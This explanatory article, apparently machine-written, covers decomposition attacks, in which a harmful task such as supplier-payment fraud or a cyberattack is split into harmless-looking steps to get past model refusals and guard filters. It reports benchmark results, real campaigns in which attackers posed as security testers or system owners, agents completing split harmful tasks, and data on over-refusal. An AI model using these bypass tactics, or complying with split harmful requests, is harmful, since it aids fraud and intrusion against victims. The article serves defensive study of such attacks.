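# Judging multi-step requests as a whole: how language models can take context and intent into account in safety decisions

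## What does it mean to judge a request one step at a time?

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer these models as chat assistants and agents, which can also use tools to search a database, edit a file or send a message. The companies train their models to decline requests that would help someone do serious harm, and many also run separate filters on users' messages and the model's answers. They developed both safeguards largely to judge single requests.

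A user can split a harmful task into steps that each look harmless, so that the harm shows only when the steps are combined. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. A safeguard that judges each step alone will tend to let the whole task through. The alternative is to judge each step together with the conversation it belongs to, the job an agent is doing, or everything the same user has asked before.

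A fraud can consist of ordinary office work. Suppose an employee wants to divert a payment that the company owes to a supplier. An assistant with access to the accounts should refuse if the employee says so outright. But the employee can instead ask it to list the invoices due this month, correct the supplier's details, fill in a payment form and send a routine confirmation. Accounts clerks do all of these things every week, and an assistant that refused any of them would be no use to a clerk. What makes the requests fraudulent is that the corrected details belong to someone else's account, and a person who reads all four together has at least a reason to ask whose it is. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents a test set of 253 harmful tasks of this general kind. Three safety filters that were given the pieces one at a time labelled about 97% of them harmless.

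### What the model has in front of it

A chat model normally stores nothing between messages. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface is usually stateless, so the application sends the full conversation with every new message. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic hold the conversation for a few minutes. Software turns the list of messages into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model processes, with markers showing who wrote each message. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that the model only continues that sequence.

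When the fourth office request arrives, the model's input usually includes the first three requests and its own replies, so it has the earlier context even if it treats the fourth as an unrelated task.

Sometimes the model can't see the earlier steps of a request. It can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and Google's *Manage application history* advises developers to prune a long history, either by keeping only the most recent messages or by replacing older ones with a summary. Both methods can remove an early step. The model also can't see the user's other conversations unless the application adds them.

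### How a model learns to refuse

Refusals come mostly from two kinds of training. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model example requests with the answers they want and adjust its weights to make those answers more probable. The penalty for each token in the desired answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is about 2.3 for a probability of 10% and about 0.1 for 90%. This training can take little data. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) uses 80 harmful requests paired with short refusals and 80 harmless ones paired with ordinary answers. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a training set with about 5% refusals is often enough to get safe responses to some 95% of toxic prompts.

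In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. *RISA* (2026) traces the usual method to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose developers combined demonstrations with a reward learned from people's rankings of its outputs. A later method skips the separate reward and learns directly from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. *TRACE* (2026) aims at safety over several turns, but it trains on 400 such pairs, each answering a single isolated request.

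*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used to train its models to sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse. It shows the weakness of this approach with two prompts that ask for the same technical details. OpenAI's o3 answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the blunter one. The paper's replacement method bases the reward on the model's answer, multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A detailed but dangerous answer might earn 0.9 × 0 = 0, a curt refusal 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a general overview that stays within the rules 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

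This is an improvement for dual-use requests, whose answers can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. It is less clear that this helps with the fraud, where the answer to each step is as harmless as the question, so scoring each answer on its own gives no grounds for caution.

Training on isolated requests also transfers badly to conversations. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) compares safety scores for small models that handle both images and text. Models trained with one method scored 73 on single requests and 27 over several turns; with another method, scores fell from 74 to 24. Those tests cover multi-turn pressure in general, so they do not isolate the effect of splitting a task. The problem can also occur without an attacker. In THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI's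 *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announces updates for cases where the risk emerges over time.

### Filters before and after the model

The other safeguard is a guard model, a separate model that developers train to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. In the typical layout, according to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), one filter checks the user's prompt before it reaches the model and another checks the response before it reaches the user. *Defensive M2S* (2026) credits Llama Guard, a 2023 model with six categories of harm, with pioneering the approach. The output is usually short. In *Safety Context Injection* (2026), it is a label (safe, unsafe or controversial) and a risk category.

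Such a filter can receive a whole conversation and still judge only one step. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) uses instructions that limit the verdict to either the last user message or the last reply. Under those instructions, "safe" is the right verdict for "correct the supplier's details".

Anthropic found a related limit in its first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which screened inputs and outputs with separate filters. These filters cut the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. But further testing revealed two gaps. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking segments for the model to reassemble, or have the model disguise its answer so that the output looked harmless by itself. Anthropic then switched to a classifier that had the same information but read each output together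 with its input, and successful attempts fell by more than half.

### How researchers measure success and cost

The attack success rate is the percentage of harmful test tasks that an attacker gets completed. It depends heavily on the test's rules, especially how many tries the attacker gets and who decides what counts as a success.

Evaluating a detector requires at least two numbers. Recall is the share of harmful cases it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 conversations, 20 of them harmful, and flags 16 of the harmful ones and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Its recall is 80% and its false-positive rate is 5%, but 49 of its 65 flags are wrong. In most services, harmful conversations are probably much rarer than one in fifty, which makes the share of wrong flags even higher. This is why providers care about fractions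 of a percent. Anthropic reports that its newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use, which would still be 500 in every million.

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent users. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. If two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A high AUC does not guarantee good recall at a false-positive rate a provider would accept.

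The model itself can make the equivalent mistake, called over-refusal, when it declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to refuse requests for political persuasion. Refusals on that topic rose from 9% to 85%, but over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, also rose from 2% to 74%. An attack success rate is hard to interpret without an over-refusal rate beside it, since a model that refuses everything would score zero, the best possible result.

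### How much of the record a safeguard can see

Methods that consider more than a single step differ mainly in how much context they use. A trajectory is the ordered record of a conversation or agent run up to a given point, including tool calls and their results. A monitor is a system outside the main model that reads a trajectory and flags or stops it. A stateful defence stores earlier queries and judges new ones together with them.

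| Scope | In view | What the fraud looks like | Out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | One message or reply | A correction to a supplier's entry | Everything before it |
| Conversation level | One dialogue | Four requests about one supplier and one payment | Files and tool results that the dialogue does not quote; other dialogues |
| Task level | One agent run with its tools and files | A change of bank details, then a payment to the same supplier | The user's other runs and chats |
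| Account level | All of a user's sessions | Related steps over several days | Other accounts, other companies' models, work done by hand |

A more capable model is not enough to move up from one row to the next. Because the interface is normally stateless, judging at the account level requires someone to store a user's past sessions, find the related ones and give them to a judge. A conversation-level check mostly avoids the extra computing and loss of privacy this involves.

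### Where attackers organise their intent

The split-up fraud is a multi-turn jailbreak, which is any attempt to get a forbidden answer over several messages. The other well-known approach is gradual escalation, in which the user starts with innocent questions and works up to the forbidden one.

A defender needs more context to detect splitting, but that context can make escalation harder to detect. An escalating conversation often ends in a message that asks for something plainly forbidden, after earlier turns meant to make it seem acceptable. A judge who saw only the last message might well refuse it. The fraud contains no such message. Its last step is as ordinary as its first, and the user can put the results together outside the chat.

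The broadest map of these attacks comes from Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (the title stands for "systematisation of knowledge"), who searched the literature up to August 2026 and found 45 distinct methods. They sort them by where the attacker organises the harmful intent:

- in the queries, whose content gradually shapes how the model interprets later ones;
- in the course of the dialogue, which the attacker plans in advance or revises after each reply;
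- in branches, where the attacker explores several related versions of a conversation and uses what one reveals to steer the others;
- in separate sessions, each of which holds only part of the goal.

Most methods have several of these labels. Sorting them involves judgement, and two reviewers working independently agreed on 40 of the 45. Decomposition attacks are listed under queries when all the pieces stay in one dialogue, and under separate sessions when the pieces are spread across several.

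Li and colleagues also code each method by the smallest scope at which the intent becomes visible. They judge that a single turn is enough for 6 of the 45 methods, while 28 need the whole session and 11 need linked sessions or branches. Only three of those 11 split the goal across separate sessions, which may reflect what researchers find convenient to test more than what attackers prefer. The scheme has no separate level for an agent's tools and files, which Li and colleagues treat as a channel through which any of these attacks can run.

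One of their experiments helps show whether length alone makes a conversation dangerous. They put 100 harmful requests to several models directly, with up to ten reworded retries after a refusal, and after a gradual build-up. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a request counted as a success if any response reached 4. The attack success rates for the three methods were 12%, 18% and 71% on GPT-4o, which was grading its own answers, and 5%, 9% and 44% on Llama-3.3-70B. Extra messages made little difference unless they built up gradually to the request. Both models date from 2024. The experiment covers only escalation, so it is weak evidence about tasks split across sessions.

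### Three meanings of "understanding context"

When a developer announces that a model now understands context better, this could mean that the model has access to the earlier steps, that it infers the purpose behind them, or that it acts on that inference by refusing, asking a question or giving a more limited answer.

The fraud can get past the model at each of these points. If the application has pruned the first two requests, the model cannot connect them with the payment form. Even if all four requests are present, the model may treat them as unrelated tasks. It may also infer that the payment is being diverted and fill in the form anyway, because each instruction resembles those it has learned to follow. Better storage solves only the problem of missing requests. Training a model to reason about purpose may help it connect the requests, but it may also lead the model to suspect a clerk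 who is updating a supplier's details for a legitimate reason. A model that recognizes the purpose and still complies needs to change how it responds when it detects signs of fraud.

Most safety tests score only the final answer, which makes these failures hard to tell apart. Some newer tests also examine whether the model understood the request. *SafeRBench* (2025) checks whether a model infers the user's intent in its written reasoning before turning to a safe alternative. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether a model recognizes a request's purpose and how it responds. It found that adding concrete detail to a risky request lowered the refusal rate by 17.5 percentage points, even where the model had identified the purpose of both versions.

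## How often do models complete a harmful task that arrives in pieces?

Kothamasu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built the DecompBench test set to find out what agents do when a harmful task arrives in pieces. The filter test, in which about 97% of the pieces passed, was a preliminary check. They released DecompBench in June 2026 with results for three agents and later added four more. Six of the seven agents refused roughly 90% of the harmful tasks when a single message stated the whole task, but completed between 43% and 68% of the same tasks when they arrived in pieces.

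### How DecompBench builds its tasks

The agents work in a simulated company that runs real software, including a database, a code repository, file storage and a chat service. The 253 tasks cover eight kinds of harm: data theft, destruction of systems or data, tampering with audit records, harassment, unauthorized access, financial crime, social engineering and attacks on the software supply chain. The financial crimes include invoice tampering, so the supplier fraud from the previous section would fit among them.

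Not every harmful task is suitable for a test of splitting. If researchers cut up a task from an older benchmark, some pieces may still be plainly harmful, and others may be steps that no real attacker would take. Kothamasu and colleagues therefore designed new tasks to meet four conditions:

- the task as a whole is clearly harmful;
- it takes several steps that depend on one another;
- each step is harmless by itself, but together they complete the task;
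- the whole task is too hard for a weak model without safety training.

The last condition matters because an attacker who could give the whole task to an unrestricted model would have no reason to split it. The researchers checked this condition by giving the whole tasks to a small Llama model that had lost its ability to refuse. The model refused none of the tasks but did not complete any of them.

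The tasks came from 101 handwritten outlines. Each outline is a directed acyclic graph, a diagram without loops in which points stand for steps and arrows run from each step to the steps that need its result. In the supplier fraud, one arrow would run from finding the supplier's entry to changing the bank details, and another from there to the payment. Software filled each point with a suitable action from a catalogue of 335, such as querying a database or posting a message, so one outline could produce several tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out implausible combinations. GPT-4o then described each task as a goal, without listing the steps, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

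GPT-4o also split the tasks into pieces. Its input was only the finished task and a description of the company's systems, roughly what an attacker would have. It produced 1,522 pieces, averaging about six per task and ranging from three to nine.

One person read a random sample of 150 pieces and agreed with each of the three filters at least 94% of the time. A filter that reads each piece alone and passes 97% of them flags about 46. Even if each flagged piece came from a different task, only 18% of the tasks would contain one, and the filter would flag nothing in the other 82%.

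### What the seven agents did

Each task has a list of checks on the final state of the company's systems, such as whether the database contains a particular row. A language model judges matters that fixed rules can't settle, such as whether a forged document is plausible. The task counts as completed only if it passes every check. It counts as refused if the agent explicitly declines it or, in the split version, declines any of the pieces.

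| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split | Failed without refusing, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% | 26.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% | 26.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
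| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% | 66.1% |

The figures for GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-30B are averages of three runs, and the others come from single runs. Completion rates on split tasks varied by only two to four percentage points between runs, so chance does not explain the gap between whole and split tasks. An agent had about six chances to refuse each split task, and a single refusal counted as refusing the whole task.

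Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight coding model, is the outlier. It refused fewer than a quarter of the whole tasks, so refusal was not its main obstacle, yet splitting still doubled its completion rate, probably in part because small steps are easier to carry out. The same effect probably helped the other agents, five of which attempted between 4% and 12% of the whole tasks and completed none. Splitting therefore seems to help an attacker both by hiding the purpose and by doing some of the agent's planning. DecompBench does not separate these effects, although the fall in refusals is clear evidence that splitting hides the purpose.

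On split tasks, refusals accounted for at most 32% of any agent's failures. Kothamasu and colleagues classified the rest as execution errors. The most common cause for four of the seven agents was incorrect use of the company's software, such as a malformed command. In GPT-5-mini's failed attempts, 57% of the first errors came in the last third of the sequence, when most of the preparation was complete.

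Some of these failed attempts still did harm. In one category, the agent took the harmful action but produced an unconvincing record, and in another, the record revealed the intent. Claude Opus 5 completed 43% of the split tasks but passed 62% of all the individual checks.

Claude Opus 5 more often failed without refusing than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, which is a little surprising because Haiku is a much smaller model from the same company. The scoring may partly explain this, since every failure without an explicit refusal counts as an execution error, even if the agent became suspicious and quietly left out a step. The list of causes has no category for such omissions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also refused more of the split tasks than the other agents did, but they still raised no objection to more than four in five.

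### The agents never saw the pieces together

The researchers cleared the conversation history after every piece to imitate attackers who use a different account for each step. The agent received each piece as a new request, in a company whose systems the earlier pieces had already changed. In the supplier fraud, an agent working on the payment form could find the new bank details in the database, but it would have no record of having changed them.

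DecompBench therefore measures the gap between judging a task as a whole and judging each piece alone, but it does not test whether context would close that gap. Such a test would need to give the agents the same pieces in a single conversation with the history intact.

The history might let an agent connect the steps and refuse, but it might also help the agent finish the task, since agents sometimes failed because they misread or overwrote a value from an earlier piece. Refusals would probably not return to 90%, because the single-message version states the harmful goal openly, while an agent with all the pieces would still have to infer it.

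### Why other benchmarks show a smaller gap

Kothamasu and colleagues also ran three of their agents once on each of two older benchmarks. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025), one of the two, uses similar company software, but its 356 tasks were not designed to be split. In many of them, the user means no harm, and the danger comes from a careless shortcut or a manipulative colleague. Kothamasu and colleagues found 99 tasks with a malicious user. GPT-5-mini completed 59% of these as written and refused 24%. An attacker would often not need to split such a task, so the benchmark leaves less room to measure what splitting adds.

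The problem also appears when nobody has deliberately split the task. Among runs in which an agent got far enough to face the risk, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found unsafe behaviour in 49% to 73%, depending on the model. In some of these runs, the agent's steps were each safe on their own but together led to an unsafe result.

*Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents the other benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, which spreads existing harmful tasks over several turns of a conversation. On its 365 tasks, splitting raised GPT-5-mini's completion rate from 33% to 49% and lowered its refusal rate from 46% to 24%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-30B also completed more of the tasks and refused fewer when they were split.

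The increase is much smaller than on DecompBench, mainly because the agents already completed about a third of the tasks when given them in a single message. GPT-5-mini still refused 24% of the split tasks on MT-AgentRisk, compared with 6% on DecompBench. It may refuse more often when the pieces belong to one conversation, or the pieces on MT-AgentRisk may be easier to recognize as harmful because the original tasks were not designed for splitting. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

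DecompBench's large gap therefore applies to tasks that a model would almost always refuse if the user stated them openly. Splitting a request makes less difference when models often carry it out anyway.

### Splitting in real attacks

The best-documented real case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. The group's software divided each attack into technical tasks that each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation" and gave them to separate Claude agents. The software kept track of the overall attack and combined the results across sessions.

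Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved important steps. They made perhaps four to six decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter summary. The AI sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

Besides splitting up the task, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key". The operators probably relied on it heavily, because some of the work was far less innocent than a typical DecompBench piece. The agents tested stolen passwords, searched through private data and sorted it by intelligence value. These actions are suspicious even without knowledge of the earlier steps, unless the owner appears to have given permission.

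The attack came to light because of its sustained activity. This gives some support to judging a longer record of activity, although the campaign was already well under way by then. Anthropic took another ten days to map its full extent and banned accounts as it found them.

Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the networking company Cisco, published a broader collection of cases in August 2026. It analyzed prompt logs from attackers' computers, which ran coding tools including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos found that attackers seldom needed elaborate methods. One of the most common was simply claiming to own the system they wanted to attack. Other attackers described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. Talos also found attackers who successfully split risky work across sessions and files.

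The clearest example of splitting in the logs is Hephaestus, a framework that ran attacks without supervision, mainly against organizations in Southeast Asia. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen specialized agents, none of which had the full objective. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected.

In other cases the attacker got what they wanted even though the relevant context appeared in the conversation. One user asked for software to test how well their home network could withstand a flood of traffic. The model built it, and later messages suggested that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model then objected repeatedly, but it had already delivered the basic tool. Even a safeguard that reads the whole conversation can't act on evidence before it appears.

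Another user was preparing a mass mailing to tens of millions of addresses. The model noticed that the recipients had no connection with the sender and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The user then falsely claimed, without proof, that the recipients were former customers. Although the earlier context supported a refusal, the model accepted this claim and invented an explanation for list names that pointed to other companies.

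The logs also contain refusals that attackers did not overcome. Models sometimes would not test a company's systems without written authorization. One attacker who met resistance switched to a model without safety restrictions, which did the work.

### Why nobody can give a rate for real attacks

DecompBench's percentages describe what happens once someone has chosen a suitable task and split it, so they don't measure how often people try this. The real cases don't measure that either, but they do show that attackers split tasks and that it sometimes works.

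Talos does not count how many of its logs contain each method. The headline of Mascellino's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (2026) emphasizes splitting, but Talos gives more prominence to claims of ownership. The attackers had exposed the material online by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), so the sample probably underrepresents people who cover their tracks.

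Anthropic chose the cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) because they were the most notable and novel, and it says they are not typical. It reports that the 2025 espionage campaign's way of operating has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. This is evidence that automated attack frameworks have become more widespread, but it does not show what share of misuse involves splitting a harmful task into pieces.

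The largest count comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only accounts with enough detail to classify and sorted them by attack technique. Its categories do not show how each user got past the safeguards.

In their results, the espionage group received the highest possible risk score, 100, but used only 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. It differed from other accounts in how it chained the techniques together, so a safeguard that judged each step separately and counted the suspicious ones would not have singled it out.

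This evidence may make elaborate splitting look more common than it is, because companies publish striking cases. But well-split attacks are also harder for providers to notice, so many may never come to light. A provider could estimate the rate more accurately by sampling accounts at random, linking each account's sessions, and having reviewers look for tasks that only make sense together. This would still miss attackers who divide the work between several accounts or several companies' models.

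## Why can the whole reveal what no single step does, and where does this stop?

*SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, gives a formal condition for cases like the supplier fraud. A careful reader must find no harm in the instruction or in any single screen the agent encounters, but must see harm when they are considered together.

When a task meets this condition, the whole contains information that no single part does. A detector may still be unable to use it, because harmless users can produce similar combinations. How well a detector can do depends on how often harmful and harmless users produce each record.

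### The best any detector can do

Suppose a detector reads a user's record of one or more steps and either flags it or doesn't. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its recall and the share of harmless users it doesn't flag. With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, its balanced accuracy is (80% + 95%) / 2 = 87.5%. Flagging users at random gives 50%, and so does flagging everyone.

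The total variation distance, or TV, measures how much the records of harmful and harmless users differ. For any set of possible records, the share of harmful users whose records fall in the set can differ from the share of harmless users whose records do. TV is the largest such difference over all sets. It is 0 if both groups produce every record equally often, and 1 if no record could come from both.

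The records a detector flags are one such set, so its recall minus its false-positive rate cannot exceed TV. Its balanced accuracy is 1/2 plus half of that same difference. Therefore:

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

Xu (2026) gives a short proof of this bound in *The Oversight Gap* and notes that the inequality is classical. A detector reaches the bound if it flags exactly the records that are more likely to come from a harmful user than from a harmless one. No provider knows these probabilities exactly, so the bound describes an ideal, but it holds for every detector that sees only the record, however capable the model behind it.

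Letting a detector see more steps never lowers TV, as long as users behave the same way. Any detector built for the first three steps can also run on four by ignoring the last, so the best detector for four steps is at least as good as the best for three. But attackers who learn that someone is reading the whole record may change what they do, and that changes TV.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a company has two suppliers, A and B, and each step a user takes concerns one of them. Harmless users pick a supplier at random at each step, while harmful users pick one at random at the start and stay with it because they are working towards a single payment.

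The two groups can't be told apart from a single step, because both deal with supplier A half the time. TV is therefore 0, and no detector can beat 50% balanced accuracy. With two steps, the harmful users' choices always match, while the harmless users' choices match only half the time. A detector that flags every match catches all the harmful users and wrongly flags half the harmless ones, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. With k steps, a harmless user's choices all match with probability 2 × 2^(−k), so TV is 1 − 2 × 2^(−k) and the best balanced accuracy is 1 − 2^(−k).

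| Steps in view | Harmless users whose steps all match | TV | Best balanced accuracy | Best if 10% of harmless users also stay with one supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.5 | 75% | 72.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 0.75 | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 0.94 | 96.9% | 92.2% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.998 | 99.9% | 94.9% |

The three-step detector has the same balanced accuracy as the one with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, but it flags a quarter of harmless users, which few providers would accept.

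The last column adds harmless users who have a good reason to stay with one supplier, such as a clerk updating that supplier's records. In computer security, authorized testers can resemble attackers in the same way. If a share q of harmless users behaves exactly like the harmful ones, TV is multiplied by (1 − q). With q at 10%, balanced accuracy cannot exceed 95%, no matter how many steps are observed.

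Because attackers are rare, harmless users who show the same pattern can outnumber them even when q, the share of harmless users who do so, is tiny. If one user in 10,000 is harmful and q is 0.1%, about ten of every eleven people flagged are innocent, even with a very long record.

The gain also disappears if harmful users take each step from a different account, because each account then shows only one step. Accuracy returns to 50% unless something else links the accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, without such a link, the same record could have come from either one attacker who combines the answers or several unrelated users who don't.

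In this example each new step helps a little, but sometimes the steps reveal nothing unless the detector has all of them. Suppose the harmful users' choices look random except that they always deal with supplier A an even number of times. If one step is missing, the remaining steps look exactly like a harmless user's. A detector that reads every step can reach 75% accuracy, while one that misses a single step stays at 50%. Real tasks are rarely this neat, but an application that prunes old messages could lose a much larger share of the information than of the text.

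### Actual detectors fall well short

Xu tested how close language models come to the bound. The models read short exchanges in which a customer asks for a personal detail and the assistant gives either the customer's own or someone else's. Xu set TV exactly by controlling how often a leaked value was obviously of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address.

At a TV of 1, where perfect accuracy is possible, a 20-line program scored 100%, while nine language models averaged 60.9% and the best reached only 70%. Xu then asked, in one added sentence, whether the value was the right kind for the field. Among the seven models tested both ways, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. At a TV of 0, the same sentence made no difference, as the bound requires.

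Much of the shortfall therefore came from models lacking information about what to check. The test was about leaks between customers, and it included models that are no longer current, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Still, a monitor for split-up tasks may also need information about which relations between steps matter, such as a change of bank details shortly before a payment.

Whether a detector benefits from seeing the whole plan also depends on its training. *PlanGuard* (2026) tests detectors for robots on 50 tasks, each with a safe plan and an unsafe one whose steps all look safe separately. EMBGuard-2B, a detector for single subtasks, did no better with the complete plan than with one step at a time. PlanGuard's own detector, which was trained on complete plans, did better when it saw the complete plan.

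Guard models show a similar weakness on *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents that operate a computer. None of the four tested flagged more than 5% of the first steps. They did better when they received all the steps of a task together, but the best still flagged only 27% of the tasks, and the other three flagged between 15% and 17%.

### Could a better judge of single steps be enough?

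In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues claim to prove that a better classifier of single steps cannot close the gap. Their paper appeared at a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In their setting, the user sends one ordinary-sounding business request, and a language model divides it into three subtasks. Classifiers check each subtask before other agents carry it out, but nothing checks the plan as a whole.

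The proof uses a "fragmentation score", which is 1 minus the highest risk score that any classifier gives any subtask. The first theorem is that a plan passes every classifier with threshold τ exactly when its fragmentation score is above 1 − τ. Suppose the highest risk score is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5. The fragmentation score is then 0.7, which is above 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the plan passes.

The theorem is true, but it only restates the definition that a plan passes when its highest risk score is below the threshold. It also holds the classifiers' scores fixed, and an upgrade would change those scores. If a better classifier gave the same subtask a score of 0.6, the fragmentation score would fall to 0.4 and the classifier would block the plan. The theorem would still be true, so it can't show that upgrades are useless.

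According to the second theorem, the attacks consist of safe subtasks that form an unsafe plan. This follows from how Ahad and colleagues chose the cases, because they count a plan as an attack only if every subtask passes the classifiers and a judge of the whole plan finds it unsafe. They also call a subtask safe if it passes today's classifiers, which does not guarantee that it is safe.

A stronger assumption does support their conclusion. If every subtask is harmless by itself, as in SEAM's condition, a perfect judge of single steps would approve each step and therefore the whole plan. Stopping the plan at the level of steps would require blocking something that harmless users also need. Whether a particular attack meets this assumption is an empirical question.

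The paper's data suggest that in many of its cases, a single step is enough to reveal a problem. In 12 of the 14 scenarios, a language model that saw the subtasks one at a time gave at least one of them 4 out of 5 for violating policy, the score the paper requires of a harmful plan. A better judge of single steps might therefore have stopped many of these plans. It might also have stopped legitimate ones, since the same model wrongly objected to 5 of 14 plans written to comply with the rules.

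The evidence for the proposed remedy, a judge that reviews the whole plan, is also weak. The judge and a set of data-flow rules together caught all ten confirmed attacks, but a plan counted as a confirmed attack only if this same judge had called it unsafe. The judge raised no false alarms on eight harmless plans, but with so few plans, the true false-positive rate could still be around 30%.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a cleaner argument for checking the whole, because it defines harm without reference to any classifier. It describes a system by its capabilities and by rules for which combinations produce new ones. If one agent has capability A, another has B, and a forbidden capability requires both, each agent is safe alone but the pair is not. In the fraud, the ability to change bank details and the ability to make payments combine in this way.

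Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new. In practice, it means that approving every component separately does not guarantee that the system they form is safe. About 43% of 900 tool-using runs from public benchmarks contained a step that needed several earlier results at once, so such dependencies are common. That figure describes ordinary work and does not measure how often the combinations are harmful.

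### When the whole record is not enough

A computer can quickly work out what a combination of capabilities makes possible if someone has listed all the capabilities and rules. General-purpose agents are harder to check because they can write and run their own programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can always predict whether such an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If the agent's context and running time are limited, an algorithm exists, but the problem belongs to a class with no known method that stays fast as cases grow.

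These are worst-case results, and many ordinary agents may be easy to check. The results also concern predicting what an agent will do. Monitoring what it has already done is easier, although the monitor may detect the harm too late.

Another problem is that the deciding fact may not be in the record. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that the harm of an action depends partly on what the user had the authority to allow, which cannot be determined from the text alone. A clerk whose supplier has changed banks and an employee who is diverting a payment could send the same four requests. Telling them apart would require information from outside the requests, such as confirmation from the supplier.

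A detector can still be useful in such cases. Xu distinguishes between a record that could come from either kind of user and one that both kinds produce equally often. For example, fraudsters might change bank details just before an unusually large payment more often than honest clerks do. TV would then be above zero, and a detector could do better than chance even if it couldn't classify any one person with certainty.

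When TV is exactly 0, reading more of the same kind of evidence doesn't help. In a case where TV stayed at 0, Xu lengthened the transcripts from 2 turns to 64, and the monitors' accuracy remained between 49.6% and 50.3%. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), a study of groups of agents that explore a system through harmless-looking requests, lists the defender's remaining options: bring in new information (such as stronger proof of authorization), disclose less, or accept that some attacks will succeed.

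### Limiting what the answers give away

In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) work out what it would take for a model to disclose less. Their adversary asks permitted questions and infers from the answers something the model would refuse to tell, so no single answer has to contain anything forbidden. For example, someone planning a scam might ask how people build trust, a question a new care worker might also ask.

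Glukhov and colleagues therefore measure how much the answers change the adversary's beliefs. The impermissible information leakage is p′ × log(p′/p), where p is the probability that the adversary gives the correct answer beforehand and p′ is the probability afterwards. If the probability rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × log 9, or about 1.98 with natural logarithms. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02, because the adversary is still very unlikely to give the correct answer.

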